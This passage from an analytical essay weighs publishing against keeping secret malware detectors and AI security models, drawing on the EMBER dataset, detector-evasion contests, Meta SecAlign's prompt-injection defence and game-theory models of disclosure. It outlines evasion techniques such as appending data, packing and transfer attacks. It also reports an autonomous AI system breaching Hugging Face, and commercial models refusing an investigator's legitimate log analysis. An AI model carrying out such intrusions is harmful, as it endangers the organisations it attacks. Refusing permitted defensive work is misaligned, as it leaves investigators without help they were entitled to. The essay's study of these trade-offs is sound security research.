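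Endgame held back the files themselves because copyright protects many harmless programs and malware is dangerous to people who don't know how to handle it. Researchers with access to a malware library could use the hashes to find the originals.

This was close to full publication in the table above, but Endgame didn't sell this detector. Elastic's *Introducing Ember*, the launch announcement, warned readers not to use the model as antivirus software. It was not optimised or regularly updated, and it performed worse than most commercial products, including Endgame's own MalwareScore. The announcement also offered the model as a target for research on evasion. The model scored 0.9991 on a scale where 1 means ranking every malicious file above every harmless one, but Anderson and Roth called the dataset relatively easy. They had included a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products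 flagged it, and as harmless only if none did.

Endgame's researchers defended such releases in February 2019, after OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use it for fake news and phishing. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* concedes that giving an adversary the source code of a modern detector "certainly can aid an attacker". The researchers judged the release worthwhile because students and defenders needed to learn how such detectors fail, and defenders who know a model's weaknesses can prepare for them. Open models also let others check published results, which matters because researchers can easily overtrain a model or show only its best examples.

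They also defended the earlier release of a program that learned by trial and error to alter malware until it evaded a detector. The detector it targeted resembled commercial products but didn't copy any of them. They argued that a criminal would have to do a lot of work to use the method successfully, and that there were much easier ways to avoid detection. Endgame published the best known defence along with the attack.

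The essay sets out four principles for deciding on a release:

- Debate it beforehand with people who have no stake in publication.
- Follow established disclosure practice, which includes warning affected parties early and giving them generous time.
- Expect public criticism and welcome it.
- Give others the benefit of the doubt when they decide to release or withhold their work.

The researchers didn't think every model should be public. They suggested that someone who considers a model dangerous should be able to submit it for review and, if the reviewers agree, publish a report with ways to reduce the danger. The principles are sensible rules for conducting a debate, but they don't set a limit on how much help to attackers is acceptable. The second principle is also hard to apply to a benchmark, because a weakness in the benchmark may also exist in many companies' products, and the researchers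 may not know which companies to warn.

In a retrospective published with *EMBER2024*, the original researchers count more than 600 citations of EMBER from over 350 institutions since its release. They sorted a sample of the citing papers by topic with help from a language model, and found that 36.2% were about defence and 18.1% about attacks. Most of the rest were surveys and other datasets. Joyce and colleagues report that teachers use EMBER at every level from high school to graduate school.

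These figures are good evidence that the release stimulated research, which was its stated aim, but they can't show whether the release made computers safer. One effective attack paper could matter more than two modest defence papers, and criminals who learned from EMBER would not have cited it.

### The 2019 evasion contest

In August 2019, a month after Skylight published its bypass of Cylance's product, Endgame and two partners invited people to attack three open models. Contestants received the models' code and trained weights, along with 50 malicious Windows programs. They earned a point each time an altered program got past a model and still worked, so a perfect score was 150. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* justified the contest on the ground that there is "no security by obscurity". Endgame hoped that defenders would learn which changes an attacker can make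 without breaking a program, and then train their models to detect programs altered in those ways.

The targets were the EMBER model and two versions of MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The second version, like the monotone mail filter, allowed no negative weights.

The organisers set the thresholds so that every model flagged all 50 programs at the start. At these settings, the EMBER model flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000 harmless files, but each MalConv model flagged more than half. No company could use a detector with so many false alarms. The MalConv settings also made the contestants' task harder, because a malicious file had to look more innocent than most harmless files to evade those models.

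About 70 people registered for the contest, and 11 got past at least one model. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, written by a co-organiser whose company tests antivirus products, reports that William Fleshman reached 150 points on 28 August, less than three weeks after the contest began. Another contestant did so a few hours later. The successful methods were simple: appending data, adding sections taken from harmless programs, and packing. Some attempts broke the malware, and faulty contest software wrongly accepted or rejected some entries, but the organisers confirmed the winning solution.

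Jakub Debski, chief product officer at ESET, provisionally scored 133. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* explains that he found one header entry that counted heavily in the EMBER model, then used customised packing to exploit it. He evaded the MalConv models by appending text that they associated with harmless files. Added text would not have fooled a strictly monotone detector, so banning negative weights seems not to have fully protected the second MalConv model against it.

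Defenders learned most when other products scanned the altered files. According to MRG Effitas, traditional signatures still caught most files with appended data. Files with added sections evaded detection more often, and even got past some commercial machine-learning products. The co-organiser suspected that some antivirus products save time by checking simple properties, such as the number of sections, before they look for signatures.

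Packing also caused false alarms. Most antivirus products can unpack files, but most machine-learning models score the packed version, and at least one flagged Windows's own calculator after the co-organiser packed it. ESET recommended unpacking files before a model scores them. ESET and MRG Effitas both advised combining several detection methods, though MRG Effitas expected this to produce more false alarms.

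The specific findings were more useful than the general advice to use layers of defence, which Endgame had already given when it announced the contest. A company could check whether its own model relied on the same header entry or whether its scanner took the same shortcut. But every contestant had the models' internals, so we can't tell from the 2019 results how much publication helped them.

In the 2020 contest, the winners again got all 50 programs past every detector, which allows a rough comparison between published and secret designs. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* explains that contestants received the EMBER model, but only the makers knew how the other two worked. Contestants could still submit files to the hidden models and see the results. The winners had entered one of those hidden models themselves, so their result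 gives only one example of secrecy failing to protect a detector.

Only 5 of about 60 people who registered in 2020 got past any model, compared with 11 of about 70 the year before. Secrecy probably doesn't explain the drop, because the EMBER model was open in both years and anyone who got past it alone would have been counted. A new tie-break rewarded using few queries, and CUJO AI noticed that contestants submitted files more cautiously.

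### Developing attacks and defences together

Language-model researchers have made a similar case for openness about defenses against prompt injection, the use of planted text such as GuardBreaker's comment to steer a model. OpenAI and Google had trained some of their models to resist such attacks but had not published the weights or what others would need to reproduce the training.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta SecAlign*, argue that this held back research because outsiders could not compare a new defence with the companies' own on equal terms, or test the companies' models with gradient-based attacks, which require the weights. The team, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, released two defended models with their weights, training code and full recipe, so that researchers could openly develop attacks and defences in response to each other.

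The method starts with an existing open model and adds a separate slot for untrusted text, such as a web page. The researchers took 19,157 examples of an instruction with some accompanying data and planted a second instruction before or after the data. They then trained the model to prefer answers that ignored the planted instruction. Training the larger model took seven hours on one machine with eight processors, so a well-equipped university group could repeat it with changes. The table gives the share of planted instructions that succeeded on four standard tests:

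| Test | Original open model | Meta SecAlign, larger model | GPT-4o (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 93.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| SEP | 88.4% | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| TaskTracker | 19.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 52.7% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

The defence lowered scores by about two percentage points on two tests of general ability and by less on the others. Publishing the recipe evidently didn't prevent the model from matching or beating a closed competitor on most of these tests. But the planted instructions came from fixed collections, and nobody had used the model's weights to design them. Adapted attacks have often broken defences with excellent scores, so the figures are weak evidence about an attacker who uses the weights. They are a starting point for the harsher tests that the release makes possible. The licence forbids commercial use, so researchers benefit from the release more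 directly than companies looking for a ready-made defence.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues more broadly for open AI models. The foundation, which supports open-source projects, published it when it joined an alliance with the chipmaker NVIDIA and other companies. It argues that outsiders can't see how a closed system fails, and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It also argues that open weights let many people look for weaknesses and build safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The foundation admits that nobody can control weights after their release and that modified versions can be hard to trace, but it thinks a stronger open ecosystem is a better response than restrictions.

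Its main example is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that broke in through a malicious dataset and spread through several internal clusters. To reconstruct the attack, the company wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

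Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. It also reported OpenAI's finding that a combination of its own models, including one not yet released, had driven the intrusion. Keeping a model's weights private had therefore not prevented its use in an attack, and the restrictions on closed models had hindered the defenders.

The incident is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model they can run themselves. Hugging Face drew that lesson and added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. But the incident is little evidence for publishing a detector. GLM-5.2 was useful for reading logs whether or not attackers could study it, while a detector has to keep working against people who are trying to get past it.

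### Rehearsing in private

The most serious objection to publishing trained weights is that an attacker can practise on an exact copy without anyone noticing. Suppose each altered version of a file has a 1% chance of evading the detector, independently of the others, and an online service closes an account after ten flagged files. An attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of success. With a private copy, the same attacker can test 500 versions, with a better than 99% chance of finding one that passes, and then send only that one. The defender sees no failed attempts, so monitoring queries does not help. An attacker who also uses the model's gradient to choose the alterations will usually need far fewer than 500 versions. The copy gives the same scores as the original, so the attacker does not have to hope that a file that evades a substitute model will also evade the real one.

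David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, raised this objection in 2025 when OpenAI released the weights of models that check text against a safety policy. He told Fortune (2025) that open models can help attackers as well as defenders, and that this release would make it easier to find ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards.

Advocates reply that determined attackers can often rehearse even when the code is unpublished. A company that installs its detector on customers' computers has already given a copy to any attacker who becomes a customer, as Skylight's researchers did with Cylance. When users pointed out on Elastic's forum that they could extract the files its security software relies on, the company answered that it had expected this and had not designed the files to be hard to obtain. It said obscurity "will not deter a persistent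 threat". Elastic publishes its detection rules, and anyone can test its malware models through the scanning service VirusTotal. The advocates' reply is strong for installed products but much weaker for a detector that runs only on the defender's own servers, where an attacker without the weights has to send queries or rely on a surrogate model.

The other reply is that defenders also benefit when people can test attacks in private. Outside researchers need the weights to run the strongest attacks, and unlike criminals, they have reasons to report what they find. In 2025, for example, Elastic offered bounties for ways past its Windows behaviour rules. The benefit to defenders outweighs the help to attackers only if researchers find the important exploits early enough for the company to fix them before criminals use them. A company that publishes weights but neither pays for reports nor updates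 the model gains little from publishing while still giving attackers the full benefit.

Endgame avoided part of the problem with EMBER by releasing a public model built like commercial detectors while keeping its own product's weights private. Researchers and attackers could both practise on the public model, but attackers couldn't be sure that a file that got past it would also get past the product.

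## The case for keeping a detector secret

People who want to keep detectors secret usually accept Kerckhoffs's principle for ciphers, but they argue that it doesn't apply to detectors because a detector has no key to change when an attacker learns too much.

### The missing key

An army that loses a cipher key can pick a new one at random in seconds. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) compare this to a hotel that reprograms a lock after a guest loses the key, rather than replacing the door.

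A detector's maker has to hide the model's decision boundary, the line between the inputs it flags and those it passes. If an attacker learns the boundary, the maker can't quickly make that knowledge useless. The maker can't pick a new boundary at random, because it must still separate malicious files from harmless ones. The boundary comes from the training data, so retraining on mostly the same data leaves it in mostly the same place. Retraining also takes new labels, computing time and another round of tests for false alarms.

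*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) uses game theory to describe how obscurity changes what an attacker knows. An attacker who faces a modern cipher knows what kind of system it is and lacks only the secret key, while one who faces an obscure system also has to find out what kind of system it is. The paper gives the example of copy protection that depends on a hidden key. A sophisticated attacker can easily work out where to look, but most attackers aren't sophisticated.

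Mrdovic and Perunicic tried to add a secret key to a detector that had none. Their detector cuts each request to a web server into words and calculates the share that never occurred in normal traffic. It normally cuts at 20 characters, such as spaces and slashes. An attacker who knows these characters can pad a malicious request with familiar words, much as spammers do. Mrdovic and Perunicic therefore proposed that each site choose its own characters at random and keep them secret, as the key. If the detector cuts at full stops, "index.html" becomes "index" and "html". If it cuts at "d" and "t", the same text becomes "in", "ex.h" and "ml". There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 20 characters from the 119 the researchers used.

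They trained the detector on four days of traffic to their department's web servers and tested it on 15 attacks. With the usual characters, at least 55% of the words in every attack packet were new, compared with less than 10% in most harmless packets. A random set of 20 characters gave almost the same result. The random key reduced accuracy only slightly in this small test, and a site could change the key by relearning the words from stored traffic.

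*KIDS* (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010) presented an intrusion detection system that uses a secret key. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker who could send the system requests and get feedback needed only a few requests to recover the key. A huge number of possible keys gives little protection if the feedback reveals the key piece by piece. An attacker who could test one character at a time would have to settle 119 small questions instead of trying 2 × 10²² combinations. An attacker might not need the key at all, because long passages copied from ordinary requests contain mostly familiar words wherever the detector splits them. Someone may still design a better key for detectors, but KIDS illustrates why that is difficult.

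### What one disclosed fact can cost

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied what an attacker gains from knowing only whether a model is defended, meaning that its makers have taken steps to make it resist altered inputs. This is a much smaller disclosure than publishing code or weights.

Fenaux and colleagues tested image classifiers, not security monitors. They collected 181 models and nine attacks that make small changes to an image's pixels. They took the images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). The attacker prepared each image on a defended or undefended surrogate model, then submitted it to the target model. The researchers chose this kind of attack because companies usually keep their models' weights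 secret and can limit queries, but neither precaution stops an attacker from practicing on a surrogate.

The table shows the average share of images that the target models misclassified:

| Target models | No attack | Attacker practises on undefended models | Attacker practises on defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
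| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attackers did better when they practised on a surrogate that matched the target, using a defended surrogate for a defended model and an undefended one for an undefended model. Against undefended models, they did better by at least 49 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet than with any defended surrogate. Against defended models, the advantage was at least 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Two of the weaker attacks were exceptions on ImageNet and worked slightly better against defended models after practice on undefended ones. How well the surrogate itself resisted attack made little difference, so attackers did not need to know how good the target's defence was.

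Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to estimate what disclosure costs. In their first game, the attacker and the defender choose at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice. For one of the attacks on ImageNet, called VNI-FGSM, the share of misclassified images depends on their choices as follows:

| | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
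| Attacker practises on undefended models | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker practises on defended models | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker wants a high number and the defender a low one. If the defender always used a defended model, the attacker would practise on defended models and get 36.41%. The defender could then reduce this to 34.84% by switching to an undefended model, but the attacker would respond by practising on undefended models and get 58.16%. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides do best by choosing at random. The defender uses an undefended model with a probability *q* that makes the attacker's two options equally good:

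58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*).

This gives *q* ≈ 0.215, and the target misclassifies 36.07% of images whatever the attacker does. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium.

The second game, a Stackelberg game, represents disclosure. The defender first announces which type of model it uses, and the attacker then responds. The defender does better to announce a defended model, which leads to 36.41% rather than 58.16%. Disclosure leaves the defender 0.34 percentage points worse off.

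Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both collections. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure did no harm on CIFAR-10 and hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet. The researchers see the result as a sign of a more general conflict between transparency and security, because the attacker learned only one fact. Publishing weights would presumably hurt the defender much more, but these games don't measure that.

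The defender suffers even this small loss only because it has to announce a single fixed choice. It could instead announce the odds, 21.5% undefended and 78.5% defended, and keep secret only which model was in use. Knowing the odds wouldn't help the attacker, because they make both of the attacker's options equally good. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method is public and the secret random choice serves as the key.

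Secrecy helps a defender more when attackers practise on the wrong kind of model. Researchers who tested attacks of this kind had usually practised only on undefended models. In the games, an attacker who did the same would cause 12.58 points less misclassification on CIFAR-10, and 4.22 points less on ImageNet, than one who could also practise on defended models. The larger benefit of hiding a defence therefore depends on attackers not thinking to practise on defended models, and they can now learn to do so from published research.

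The exact figures don't apply to malware, where an altered file has to keep working. But a surrogate that closely resembles the target probably helps there too, since the *REPLICANT* attack on Android detectors needed about half as many queries with one.

### From an open model to commercial products

Meir and Rosenberg (2020), two researchers at the security company Deep Instinct, developed an attack using the open EMBER model and then used it against commercial products. They described it that December in *Bypassing NGAV for Fun and Profit*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference. They first used explainability algorithms, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's score, to find the features that mattered most for a particular malicious file. They then changed those features, such as timestamps and checksums, one at a time without breaking the program. Earlier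 attacks on such detectors had only added features, which made the altered files easier to detect.

The altered files also evaded several commercial antivirus products. Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020), in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, attribute this to transfer, in which files altered to evade one detector also evade another. They explain that detectors tend to rely on similar features, even when they have different training data and somewhat different feature sets. The researchers did not have to take the commercial products apart, whereas Skylight's researchers had done so with Cylance's.

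Supporters of secrecy can point out that the open EMBER model let the researchers see how each change affected the score without alerting any of the companies whose products they later evaded. Advocates of openness can answer that the detectors in those products were secret and still failed. Without EMBER, an attacker would have had to collect files and train a surrogate, which takes more work but is still possible. Dark Reading's *Researchers Bypass Next-Generation Endpoint Protection* reports that the researchers declined to name the products, and it gives no success rates. The case is therefore evidence that attacks can carry over from an open model to secret products, but it doesn't show how often secrecy would have stopped them.

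Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that making detectors easier to interpret may make them easier to attack. A product that lists the reasons for each alert helps an analyst decide whether the alert is real. It also gives an attacker who owns a copy the ranking of features that Meir and Rosenberg had to calculate.

### Cal.com closes its code

The most prominent recent decision in favour of secrecy concerns ordinary software. On 15 April 2026 Cal.com, a scheduling software company that had been open source for five years, announced that it would stop publishing its production code. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive, Pumfleet, explains that finding a serious flaw used to take a skilled person a lot of time, whereas AI can now search a public codebase systematically. He compares publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault".

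Pumfleet's main example is a 27-year-old flaw that an AI system found in a version of BSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The AI produced working exploits within hours. Cal.com had found that different AI security tools reported different flaws, so it couldn't tell when its own code was safe. The company's press release, *Open source is collapsing under AI-powered threats* (2026), quotes the head of a security firm who says that open applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed ones, but it gives no data for the figure.

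Cal.com still publishes a separate version for hobbyists. The company's production code differs considerably from it and has rewritten systems for logging in and handling data. Pumfleet calls closing the code an imperfect solution and hopes to reverse the decision one day.

The chief executive of Tailscale, a network security company, was more optimistic on a panel with Pumfleet in May. He said that most software had never had a security review and that AI could now check every change, which should make software harder to attack (apenwarr, 2026, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*). Pumfleet replied that he had no access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose discoveries had alarmed the industry, and so couldn't use it to defend his own code. That complaint has since become somewhat weaker for open-source projects, because Anthropic began offering them free scans in October (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic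 offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

Pumfleet's reasoning applies directly to a detector's extractor, which is ordinary code. Attackers could use AI to study that code and find files that the extractor reads differently than the victim's computer does. But the detector's maker could run the same search, and engineers could fix the flaws that turned up.

Attackers with a detector's trained weights have been able to search for evasions automatically for more than a decade, so cheap AI changes less for them than for attackers who used to read code by hand. But Cal.com closed its code even though its engineers can repair faults one at a time. A detector's maker can't do that, so it has even more reason to keep its weights private.

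Keeping code secret is harder for an antivirus company, which installs its product on customers' machines, than for Cal.com, which can keep its code on its own servers. A reader of FOSS Force (2026), a news site about open-source software, agreed with its criticism of Cal.com's decision. The reader predicted that all software would soon be open in practice because AI is getting better at decompilation, which reconstructs readable code from a finished program. Better decompilation is a serious problem for an installed detector, but it doesn't give an attacker access to one that stays on a server.

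### Who examines a closed system

Closing a system may also change the mix of people who study it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this as a game in which hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell them. Malicious hackers usually earn more from a flaw, and a closed system is harder to examine.

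Suppose examining a closed product takes effort worth 2, and the first person to find a flaw gains 1 by reporting it or 5 by exploiting it. An honest researcher will look elsewhere, but a criminal may still find the search worthwhile. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw if the system is closed than if it is open. Assuming that a fifth of hackers are malicious, they cautiously estimate that "enough" means between 6 and about 4,300 hackers. The estimates are highest when honest and malicious hackers have nearly the same motivation.

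The proof also assumes that at least some honest hackers can examine an open system at no cost. If examining it costs everyone even a little, the result may fail when there are very many hackers, although Park and Park expect it to hold in practice.

The model fits detectors less well than ordinary software. In the model, an honest person finding a flaw counts as a success because the maker can then fix it, but a detector may have many other weaknesses that the fix doesn't address. Park and Park also define openness broadly, to include paying for reports and promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A company can do both while keeping its weights secret. Their result is therefore a better argument for welcoming outside testers than for publishing everything.

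### What delay is worth

The main criticism of secrecy is that it only delays attackers, who can query the detector, take apart a copy or practise on a surrogate model.

Its defenders can accept this and reply that delay is useful. Suppose a company updates its detector every 30 days and each update blocks the evasions that worked before. With the published weights, an attacker needs one day to find a new evasion and can use it for the other 29. Without them, the attacker needs 20 days and can use the evasion for only 10. If the search takes longer than 30 days, the attacker never gets a working evasion. In general, if the search takes *T* days and the company updates the detector every *R* days, the attacker has a working evasion for a share of the time equal to

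1 − *T*/*R*, or zero if *T* is greater than *R*.

Secrecy helps less if evasions still work after the detector is updated. An attacker who finds one after 20 days can then keep using it, so secrecy delays the attacker by 20 days in total instead of 20 days a month. Routine retraining may often leave an evasion working. A company gains more from the delay if it uses the time to change what the detector measures or to add a different kind of check. *Gaming security by obscurity* likewise describes obscurity as an ongoing process.

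Secrecy can also expose attackers, because they may have to send queries that the detector flags. If each flagged query has a 1% chance of prompting an investigation, an attacker who triggers 300 flags has a 95% chance of prompting at least one, while an attacker who triggers 10 has a chance of about 10%. Someone who practises on published weights triggers no flags until the real attack.

Attackers are working to reduce this risk. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) describes a general way to modify existing query attacks on image classifiers so that they rely less on the queries most likely to have consequences. The warning is therefore most useful to a company that runs its detector on its own servers, doesn't reveal scores, and uses features that outsiders would struggle to copy. It is of little use to an antivirus company whose product attackers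 can test offline.

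## What decides whether publication helps defenders or attackers

Keeping a detector's internals secret slows down attackers, but it also slows down outsiders who would have reported the flaws they found. Ross Anderson's 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* proves that, under standard assumptions, these two effects are equal. After some people took this to mean that open systems are never safer than closed ones, Anderson explained that the theorem was meant to draw attention to how real systems depart from its assumptions, because any advantage for one side must come from those departures.

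### Anderson's theorem

Write *r* for the number of times per hour that someone with the source code would come across a given flaw, on average. By the *K*/*t* law, the failure rate after *t* hours of testing and repair, added up over all flaws, is

sum of *r* · e^(−*rt*) ≈ *K*/*t*.

Now suppose that every flaw is λ times harder to find without the source code. If only attackers lack the code, testers remove as many flaws as before, but attackers find the remaining ones λ times more slowly:

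sum of (*r*/λ) · e^(−*rt*) ≈ *K*/(λ*t*).

If testers lack the code too, *t* hours of their work remove only as many flaws as *t*/λ hours would have removed with it. More flaws remain, and the two effects cancel:

sum of (*r*/λ) · e^(−*rt*/λ) ≈ (1/λ) · *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*.

Anderson cites an estimate by Fenton and Neil that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ = 4, *K* = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, attackers need the following time on average to find one exploit:

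| Who has the source code | Attackers' search time |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 40,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,500 hours |

The last row describes a product that outsiders tested without the code before someone stole or reconstructed it.

Anderson argues that the third row doesn't describe every closed product, even though a company's own staff always have the code, because outsiders usually do far more testing than staff. Suppose staff test a program for 20,000 hours, and then 20,000 trial users spend 100 hours each on it without the code. With λ = 4, their combined work equals 520,000 hours with the code, so an attacker without the code needs 2.08 million hours to find an exploit. If everyone had the code, the attacker would need 2.02 million hours, so secrecy adds only about 3% to the time needed.

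Detectors are different because ordinary users don't try to evade them, and a successful evasion raises no alarm for a user to report. Most of the useful testing may therefore come from staff. Suppose they work for *s* hours with the trained weights, and nobody else tests the detector while the weights are secret. An attacker then needs λ*s* hours to find an evasion. If the company publishes the weights and outsiders add *u* hours of testing, an attacker needs *s* + *u* hours. Publication therefore helps the defender only if

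*u* > (λ − 1)*s*.

With 10,000 staff hours, outsiders would have to add more than 30,000 hours if λ = 4, but only more than 5,000 if λ = 1.5. The *K*/*t* law fits detectors too roughly to make these numbers forecasts, but much of the disagreement is about two terms in the inequality, outside testing hours and λ. Advocates of openness expect many outside testers and a λ near 1, meaning that attackers manage nearly as well without the weights, while supporters of secrecy expect few testers and a large λ.

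### Assumptions that fail for detectors

Anderson's proof assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that engineers fix each one immediately.

A detector's flaws often share a cause, and Anderson describes how shared causes can help attackers first and defenders later. Many flaws in operating systems used to involve stack overflows, in which a program writes too much data into a limited area of memory. This may have helped attackers at first, because they could write one test program that bombarded a system with unsuitable inputs. Engineers later developed protections against the whole class. A detector's makers have its weights from the start, so they can look for shared causes before anyone else. If they miss one, publication gives honest outsiders and attackers the same chance to find it. The defender benefits if an honest person finds it first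 and a general repair exists.

An attacker with the weights can also use the gradient to choose each change rather than search for evasions at random, so λ varies with the detector. The weights add little for an attacker who already evades the detector within ten queries, but they could help a great deal against a filter that runs on a server and measures things outsiders can't guess.

Attackers can also learn where to look from published updates. Anderson notes that source code makes it easier to identify recent additions, which contain most of the bugs. An attacker who has two successive sets of a detector's weights could run old malware through both and pick out the files that only the newer version misses. The maker can run the same comparison before release, but it has to deal with all of these files, while the attacker needs only one.

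When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, Anderson expects people to find out sooner whether it works on an open system than on a closed one, because they can read the open system's code but may have to build special test programs for the closed one. Secrecy gives a detector's makers a head start if they follow the research, because they can try the new attack on their detector the same day, while attackers first have to build a surrogate for it.

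Immediate repair is unrealistic even for ordinary software. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson also recalls giving one vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, which the vendor spent arguing internally about which department was to blame. A detector's maker can retrain it quickly, but an evasion that worked before may still work afterwards.

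Eric Rescorla concluded that finding and disclosing flaws could do more harm than good if a system has a great many unrelated ones. Fixing one flaw hardly makes such a system safer, but announcing it makes every unpatched copy easy to attack. This is a serious objection to publishing a detector whose makers only add each reported file to the training data. It is much weaker if they remove the cause those files share, for example by making the detector ignore appended data.

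### What each side could have found alone

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for deciding whether publishing AI research increases or reduces misuse. They compare what attackers and defenders could each do after publication with what each could have done without it.

Publication gives little help to attackers who could have discovered the same thing themselves or who lack the skill to use it. It most helps those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what is public. Ready-made code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts could write it themselves from a description. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A detector's weights would therefore probably help a small criminal group more than an espionage agency that can build its own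 surrogate.

Defenders gain if publication leads more people to look for a solution, an effective solution exists, and it is easy to distribute. Ordinary software usually meets these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Fixes for locks are harder to distribute. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

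Like other software makers, a detector's maker can send every customer an update within days, as Cylance did. But it may not have a model without the weakness, which can make the problem slow to fix, like a flaw in a lock.

Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of discovering an unpublished flaw, and would then exploit it for 180 days before anyone noticed. Keeping the flaw secret exposes each user to an average of 36 days of attacks. Publishing it with a repair exposes users until the repair reaches them, so publication is better if this takes less than 36 days on average. If attackers have an 80% chance of finding the flaw, the limit rises to 144 days. Both limits should be lower, because more attackers learn of a flaw once it is published.

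Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss Grover, a model built by researchers at the University of Washington that writes fake news articles and can also help to recognise them. When the researchers discarded the articles that Grover's detector could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

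They tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. That conclusion is based largely on misuse such as faked voices, which exploits social habits that no patch can change. It is therefore weak evidence about malware detectors in general, though the Grover example does apply. The framework also covers only security, so a publication that helps attackers could still be worthwhile for science.

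### Would attackers find out anyway?

Events in 2026 provide evidence about the conditions in both theories, though they involved ordinary software. PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October its developers fixed two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation gives a more complicated account of the discovery than Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), which credits an OpenAI model. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a PHP developer noticed signs of the problem in 2024 but didn't know of a way to exploit it. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. The security firm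 Wiz reported another route on 24 August. A consultant explained in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that AI helped Calif, but a person decided where to look, building on an earlier bug.

Three teams reported the flaw within two weeks, after it had been in public code for years. If several honest teams with similar tools can find a flaw at about the same time, attackers with those tools probably can too. This weakens the case for keeping quiet about a flaw in open code. These reports don't show what attackers would have found if PHP had been closed source.

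On 17 October, four days before the flaws were published, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on a decoy server it runs to observe attackers. Amazon's advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), doesn't establish whether the attacker discovered the flaws independently or learned of them from a leak.

Makers of closed software can also use AI to search their own code. FOSS Force's *Open source speeds up application development*, an opinion piece by the head of a security software company, describes a Microsoft system of more than 100 AI agents that helped find 16 flaws in Windows. It argues that open software may seem less secure only because outsiders can examine it more easily. Comparing the number of published flaws in open and closed products therefore doesn't show which is safer.

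For a detector, the answer depends mainly on whether attackers can get hold of a copy to take apart.

### Do outsiders search and report?

OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, shows how much outside attention a project can attract. It received just over 400 security reports in 12 months, 43 of which became published vulnerabilities, according to *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* by OpenSSL's executive director, Caswell (2026). Reports rose from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70 a month by autumn 2026.

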